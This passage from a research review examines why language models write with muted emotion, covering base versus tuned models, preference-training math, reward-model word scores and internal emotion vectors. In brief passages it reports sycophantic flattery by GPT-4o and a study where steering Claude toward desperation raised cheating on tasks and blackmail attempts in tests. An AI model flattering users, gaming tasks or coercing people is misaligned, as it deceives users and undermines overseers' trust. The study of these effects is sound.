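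The difference between the two averages would be a better guide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.4% for good outcomes and 48.9% for bad ones, so it does seem to lean towards pessimism. Cho and Koshiyama don't report this difference for the base and tuned pairs. Some base models also often failed to follow the answer format, so only 58% to 63% of answers from the two larger Llama base models were usable, and about 11% from the Mistral one.

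Post-training shifted Llama's and Qwen's answers to these questions in opposite directions, although it made both families' fiction less emotionally charged. A shift in a model's wording is therefore a poor basis for predicting its judgements.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5 Mini

Emotional tone also changes when a company replaces one model with another. Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown (2026), in *Beyond the "Feeling" of AI*, gave models about 500 words of a human text, had them write the next 500, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. A classifier with the same 28 labels, trained on Reddit comments, scored each sentence. A sentence could count towards several emotions, so the rows don't add up to 100. These are the percentages for academic prose:

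| Writer | Neutral | Approval | Admiration | Optimism | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 88.6 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.5 | 31.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84.1 | 16.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.2 | 21.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

GPT-4o's academic prose is much more positive and less neutral than human academic prose. The human prose is already nearly all neutral, so a model can hardly be more neutral, and any stock phrase of praise stands out. One GPT-4o sentence, about "a necessary shift" that can "strengthen our collective resolve", scored 99% for approval.

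GPT-5 Mini is much closer to the human authors than the older model was. It shows about a third of the older model's excess approval and none of its excess admiration. Disapproval rose only from 0.4% to 0.6%, which is about half the human rate. Because these percentages are so small, the classifier's errors could account for some of these differences.

The comparison can't show which training stage changed the tone, because GPT-5 Mini is a smaller model from a later generation, and OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data and the tuning. Mansfield and colleagues cite a *New York Times* article from August 2025 on users' complaints that the new ChatGPT had become cold, and describe the change as OpenAI's fix for excessive positivity. If they are right, at least part of the change was deliberate, and a developer can alter the tone from one generation of models to the next. Findings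 about GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o may therefore not apply to their successors.

There is little evidence on later models. In the puzzle tests by Soligo and colleagues, even the most frustrated replies from GPT-5.2 were almost entirely technical, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained at most an occasional "ugh" or "argh". Most people would probably show more irritation after being told seven times that they were wrong, but nobody gave the puzzles to people for comparison.

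### The case for and against pretraining

Base models can also show muted negative emotion, as all six did in the news study by Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues, and post-training cannot have caused it in those models.

The gap varied with model size. For anger, disgust and fear combined, the smallest of the four LLaMA models scored 5.2 points below the journalists and the largest 3.2 points below, though the gap didn't shrink steadily with size. Filtering toxic text out of the training data might explain the gap, but it can't explain why the largest model had the smallest one, because all four models had the same filtering, as Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues point out. A more likely reason is that a stronger model makes better use of a grim headline, while a weaker one writes something closer to the average news paragraph, which is neutral.

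Temperature also matters here. The news study sampled at 0.7, which favours likely words and so probably favoured neutral paragraphs. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, used simply to continue texts, did very well in a comparison with human style at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0. The two main results on base models are too little anger in news, sampled at 0.7, and too much conflict in fiction, sampled at 1.2. The temperatures used would push the results in those directions. Sampling at 1 in both genres would be a fairer test of what models learn in pretraining.

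Other evidence suggests that the tone changes during post-training. In the same benchmark, the Llama 3.1 base model matched human style best overall. Johndrow also reports that Reinhart and colleagues found the largest differences from human writing in instruction-tuned models. Both results concern grammar and vocabulary in general, so they are only indirect evidence about emotional tone.

Base models don't consistently exaggerate the positive lean of ordinary human language, so that lean adds little support for the view that pretraining changes the tone. Joy was about a tenth more common in the base models' news than in the journalists', but in the *New Yorker* continuations the base model's warmth was less than a quarter of the human level. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that models don't inherit the differences in positivity between human languages, because the models' scores hardly changed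 from one language to another. However, their score doesn't measure optimism and they tested tuned models, so their result doesn't settle whether the same is true of base models' wording.

Pretraining may affect tone more in future because newer base models learn partly from pages that assistants wrote. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, davinci-002, the oldest base model in its comparison, was the last one whose training data contained no text generated by earlier language models. If assistant-written pages are as positive as Dolezal and colleagues found, a new base model could pick up an assistant's tone before its own post-training begins. Comparing it with its tuned version would then understate how much of the tone originally came from post-training.

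## Why preference training may favour milder and more positive wording

Preference training reduced the share of angry sentences in OLMo's stories, though the developers may never have wanted calmer fiction. This kind of training can turn a very slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

### How a small preference grows

In the version with a separate reward model, developers adjust a language model π to maximise

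$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's answer and *R* is the reward model's score. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The divergence *D*_KL measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards odd text that the reward model overrates.

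The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by exp(*R*/β), and *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one calls the loss of a house "devastating" and the other calls it "challenging". Suppose also that the reference model assigns them equal probability and the reward model scores the milder one 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, the milder answer becomes exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

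| β | "Challenging" relative to "devastating" | Share of answers with "challenging" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 times as likely | 88% |
| 0.10 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 0.20 | 1.6 times | 62% |

Reward models usually treat the chance that a person prefers one answer as 1/(1 + e^−gap), so a reward gap of 0.1 means raters choose the milder answer 52.5% of the time. This nearly even split among raters becomes an 88–12 split in the model's output. DPO has the same ideal solution, but training with either method may stop well short of it.

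Preference training would equally make a model blunter if raters slightly preferred words like "devastating". So the explanation needs a reason why milder or more pleasant answers would score higher.

### A taste for familiar text

Raters seem to prefer text that sounds familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even among answers matched for correctness. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also favour such answers.

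Its effect follows from the formula. Suppose the reward contains a bonus of α log π_ref(*y*|*x*) for familiar answers. Leaving out every other part of the reward, the solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature to β/(α + β). If α equals β, a model that would have written "said" 80% of the time and "snapped" 20% now writes "said" 94% of the time.

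But familiar wording isn't always mild. In a furious complaint about an airline, readers may expect a word like "disgraceful". A preference for familiar wording therefore predicts a narrower range more clearly than a positive shift. It would also make text more neutral where neutral wording is most common, as it was in the *New York Times* articles in the news study.

There is some evidence that preference training narrows the range of a model's answers. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved the diversity of answers and DPO, a form of preference training, reduced it. For 40–79% of questions in a test of truthfulness, all the answers sampled after preference training had the same meaning. Some of that agreement is welcome for factual questions, so the result is only weak evidence about emotion.

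Familiarity may influence hurried raters more. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that forcing an unsure rater to choose can produce an answer that reflects no real preference. Such choices could easily produce a 52.5% lean.

Language models used as judges may also favour predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much it favours predictable writing as a judge. If so, a judge's preference for predictable text mostly develops before post-training. This preference could matter for OLMo because GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

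### Pleasant and hostile words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences directly in reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each of ten open reward models score every entry in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000 words and word fragments, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Pleasant words scored higher, as expected for that question. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead, unpleasant words scored higher. These reward models therefore don't penalise negative words for every prompt, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that training rewards cheerfulness. Any preference for pleasant wording would have to apply when the prompt leaves the tone open, as requests for stories or advice often do.

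Other results in the study do suggest such a lean. For the "greatest" question, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. For the "worst" question, only five distinguished more sharply among unpleasant words. When the researchers searched for longer answers that scored highly, they found that replies stressing the question's subjectivity did well, especially for "worst". The best replies to the "worst" question also generally scored lower than the best replies to the "greatest" question. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a general avoidance of negative sentiment, even where it would be appropriate.

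They also propose that the wording of the rating question is a cause. Developers ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse, and people who are asked a positive question pay more attention to positive features. Asking some raters which answer is worse would test this.

Common words also scored higher, which fits the preference for familiarity. Positive words are often common, so the researchers controlled for sentiment. Word frequency then remained significantly linked to score in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question, but in only two for the "best thing ever" question.

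Preference training may also make a model's wording more positive by making it more agreeable to users. Researchers partly blame this training for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after widespread complaints about flattery. GPT-4o also expressed far more approval than human authors when it continued academic prose, where it had no user to flatter. The same training may have encouraged both the flattery and the approving prose, although a model that flatters its user can still write a bleak story.

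Training against harmful output could lower the scores of hostile words. One of the smaller reward models scored "love" at about 4.3 and "killers" and "massacres" at about −9.3. Those two low scores alone show little, because both words are terrible answers to the question. But "pathologist", which isn't a hostile word, scored almost as low, at −9.25. The names of some identity groups also scored very low, which Christian and colleagues suspect is an unintended effect of training for harmlessness.

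If a penalty for hostile wording extends to topics that are grim but not hostile, a model could lose much of the vocabulary it needs for crime fiction or war reporting. This would lower the text's anger and fear scores on the intensity lexicon, which rates words such as "brutality" by their association with those emotions. However, these tests mostly scored isolated words, and the reward models were open research models that may differ from those behind commercial assistants.

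### Tuning data and written guidance

*Narrative Flattening* suggests another source, which it did not test. Instruction data may contain too much task-like prose, such as explanations and summaries, and its style may carry over into stories.

This would change the reference model instead of the reward, and the two effects multiply, so a modest change at each stage can nearly eliminate a word. Suppose supervised fine-tuning cuts "devastating" from 50% to 20% of answers, leaving "challenging" four times as likely. If a reward gap then multiplies those odds by 7.4, "challenging" becomes about 30 times as likely, and "devastating" appears in about 3% of answers.

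A small amount of training data can noticeably affect what a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, involving a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. But emotional tone may be harder to teach by example. Before Soligo and colleagues used DPO to reduce the frustration in Gemma's replies, they tried supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm replies mixed with 500 ordinary training examples. This didn't reduce the frustration, and one variant slightly increased it. Perhaps the training data needed to include frustrated replies to avoid as well as calm ones to imitate.

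Developers also write guidelines for the people who compare answers, often asking them to favour answers that are helpful, harmless and honest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that raters interpret such terms differently. A rater who isn't sure whether an angry reply counts as harmful may choose the calm one to be safe, even if the guidelines don't mention anger.

Some developers have a direct reason to want calmer models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found that strengthening Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of desperation, or weakening that of calm, made the model more likely to cheat on tasks or attempt blackmail in tests. In a summary of this research, Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggests that strengthening representations of calm could make models less likely to write "hacky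 code". This is a proposal for future training, so it doesn't explain the tone of older models. It also concerns models working as assistants, but the same models write villains for novelists, and calmness learned in one setting may carry over to the other.

### An experiment with summaries

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) tested how preference training changes the sentiment of summaries. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles that were clearly positive or negative. They then scored the summaries with a classifier, calculated the variance of the scores, and used ROUGE-L to measure each summary's overlap with a reference summary.

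| Training | β | ROUGE-L | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | none | 35.8 | 0.210 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 36.2 | 0.184 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 36.8 | 0.121 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 37.1 | 0.073 |
| DPO | 0.10 | 36.1 | 0.168 |
| DPO | 0.20 | 36.4 | 0.152 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 36.7 | 0.141 |

At a β of 0.10, reinforcement learning cut the variance by 42%, which means a 24% smaller standard deviation, while DPO cut the variance by 20%. But reinforcement learning at a β of 0.05 preserved more variance than any DPO run, so the ranking of the two methods depends on β.

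Three annotators judged 50 pairs of summaries and found those from reinforcement learning more neutral, with an average of 2.1 for expressiveness compared with 3.4 after supervised fine-tuning. These ratings suggest that the lower variance reflects more neutral summaries rather than equally cheerful ones.

The experiment therefore supports both a neutral shift and a narrowed range, but the explanation Krasitskii and colleagues propose is less convincing. They attribute the change to the divergence penalty, which they say suppresses rare words and so removes emotional ones. Yet the penalty is zero when the new model is as likely to use each word, emotional or not, as the reference model. If "devastating" becomes rarer than it was in the reference model, the penalty should make it more likely again.

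A larger β penalises movement away from the supervised model more heavily, so it should keep the summaries closer to that model's, with a variance nearer 0.210. Instead, the models seem to have moved further away as β rose. With reinforcement learning, the variance fell to 0.073 at the largest β tested, and ROUGE-L moved further from the supervised model's score. DPO shows the same pattern on both measures.

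This is possible in principle, because variance needn't change steadily with β, but a mistake in the labels or in how the code applied β would be a simpler explanation. Reporting each run's measured divergence from the supervised model would help settle the question, since that divergence should shrink as β grows.

*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports the same trend but very different values, with variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 for the same three settings of β. The difference may arise because the earlier paper defines variance as the spread of sentiment within a text, whereas the later one measures spread across the dataset. However, the earlier paper's comparison of reinforcement learning with DPO gives 0.121 for reinforcement learning, the same figure as in the later paper.

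The claim that the penalty accounts for about 82% of the suppression has a separate problem. The researchers estimated how each part of the training objective affected the probability of emotional words, then divided each part's effects into positive and negative shares:

| Part of the objective | Positive share | Negative share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Divergence penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
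| Clipping (a limit on the size of each update) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the 82% is the negative share of the penalty's own effects, not the penalty's share of all the suppression. If the three parts had effects of equal total size, the penalty's share of the suppression would be 0.82/2.15, or 38%. A very small penalty term could have a negative share of 82% and still cause little of the suppression.

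The earlier paper attributes 62% of total suppression to the penalty, 28% to the reward and 10% to clipping. These figures are the right kind of evidence for the claim. But another table in that paper lists the reward's average effect as above zero for positive, neutral and negative words. The 28% would make sense only if it counted the individual cases in which the reward's effect was below zero.

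### Emotion representations inside models

If preference training rewards restraint, the effect might also be visible in a model's internal activity. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity on the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the model's internal activity associated with that emotion. Adding a vector to the activity made the model write text with the corresponding emotion.

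They then compared the base model with the post-trained one, measuring how closely each model's activity just before the assistant's reply matched each vector. Post-training strengthened "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad". It weakened "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged prompts, with a correlation of 0.90.

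When a prompt told the model it was basically perfect, the base model replied that it was "flattered by your kind words", while the post-trained model said such praise "makes me a bit uncomfortable". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the assistant away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility.

This is a loss of arousal, and pleasant feelings became weaker instead of stronger. It fits the OLMo stories, which lost anger but kept sadness, much better than it fits a general positive shift. However, the comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate preference training. The base model also described itself in one reply as an assistant made by Anthropic, so it had presumably already learned from some assistant text, which would make the measured change too small.

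A base model can distinguish pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones before any post-training. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The main direction along which the 171 vectors differed correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found similar correlations in two smaller tuned models, but did not test their base versions.

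Hollowell's follow-up study compared base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The table shows how well the two main directions matched human ratings.

| Gemma 2 size | Valence: base | Valence: tuned | Arousal: base | Arousal: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 9 billion | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 27 billion | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

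In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) decided in advance how large a change would count, and the average changes in these correlations fell below that threshold. A tuned model still represents fury as distinct from annoyance. If it writes less furiously, that is probably because it activates its representation of fury less often.

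The emotions that tuning strengthened or weakened in Gemma had little in common with those in Claude. In the largest Gemma model, tuning weakened "nostalgic", "regretful" and "guilty" the most, and strengthened "resigned", "docile" and "indifferent", but also "anxious" and "mad". The pattern also differed between model sizes. Hollowell measured activity on neutral dialogues, whereas the Claude study measured it just before replies to difficult prompts, so the two aren't closely comparable. Even so, the shift towards gloomier emotions in Claude may be specific to Anthropic's training.

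When Soligo and colleagues used preference training to teach Gemma 3 to stay calm, signs of negative emotion also fell in the model's middle layers. Training only layers 30–35 worked nearly as well as training every layer, but training only from layer 40 onwards was ineffective. The training therefore seems to have changed the model's internal processing as well as its final choice of words.

### What might restore the lost emotion

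Krasitskii and colleagues relaxed the divergence penalty on emotional words. At a β of 0.10, cutting the penalty by 30% raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and cutting it by 50% raised the variance to 0.167. These changes recovered 42% and 52% of the variance that reinforcement learning had removed, although the paper puts the reduction in drift at only 18% and 22%. Annotators rated the relaxed version at 2.9 for expressiveness, about halfway between the other two versions.

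The method lowered ROUGE-L by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and it needs a word list or classifier to identify emotional words during training, whose errors would affect the result. It may also be unnecessary, since lowering β to 0.05 for every word gave a variance of 0.184 and a ROUGE-L of 36.2, compared with 0.167 and 36.3 for the stronger version of the method.

The remedy also conflicts with the formula. Reducing the penalty gives the reward more influence, so if the reward favours milder words, they should become even more common. In the example with "devastating" and "challenging", cutting β by 30%, from 0.05 to 0.035, would raise the milder word's advantage from 7.4 times to about 17 times. The remedy worked in the experiment, but until someone explains the effect of β there, it's hard to predict whether it would work elsewhere.

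Another approach is to reward variety during preference training. *Narrative Flattening* cites two ways to do this. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) build preference pairs that favour rare but good answers, and Chung and colleagues (2025) add a term to DPO that rewards an answer for differing from others. Both require new training, so only someone who can tune the model can use them. Neither method specifies what should vary, so a model could change the names and settings in every story but keep the same calm tone.

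Supervised fine-tuning is another option. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that it can move a model's diversity towards that of a target dataset, whether the model starts too uniform or too varied. For emotional tone, the main difficulty would be collecting human writing with the right range of anger, fear and joy for each genre. The failed attempt to calm Gemma with supervised examples is a reason for caution.

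Making text more varied can also make it worse. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports earlier research finding that raising the temperature was only weakly related to how novel people found a text, and more strongly related to incoherence. Using angry words more often doesn't improve a text if they appear in the wrong places.

Preference training aimed at one emotion may have fewer side effects. After training Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, Soligo and colleagues found no drop in its scores on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning or emotional understanding. The training prevented outbursts better than it ended them. When the researchers started replies with extreme frustration, 38% of the continuations were still highly frustrated. Reversing the pairs might teach a model to express more anger, but the results on desperation and cheating in Claude suggest that such a model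 should be tested for bad behaviour as well as tone.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, a prompting method that needs no training. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This makes rarer answers more likely to appear, but the model has to write perhaps five answers for every one used. The model also writes the probabilities as part of its text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer.

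Telling a model what tone to use has had mixed results. Reassuring prompts lowered Gemma's average frustration score from 4.3 to 2 on the ten-point scale, but 10.5% of the replies still scored 5 or more. In the study of rephrased tweets, instructions to preserve the original sentiment didn't stop the shift towards neutral. A writer who wants an angry scene may get better results by asking for several versions, each with a different stated level of anger, because versions requested without stated levels could all be mild.
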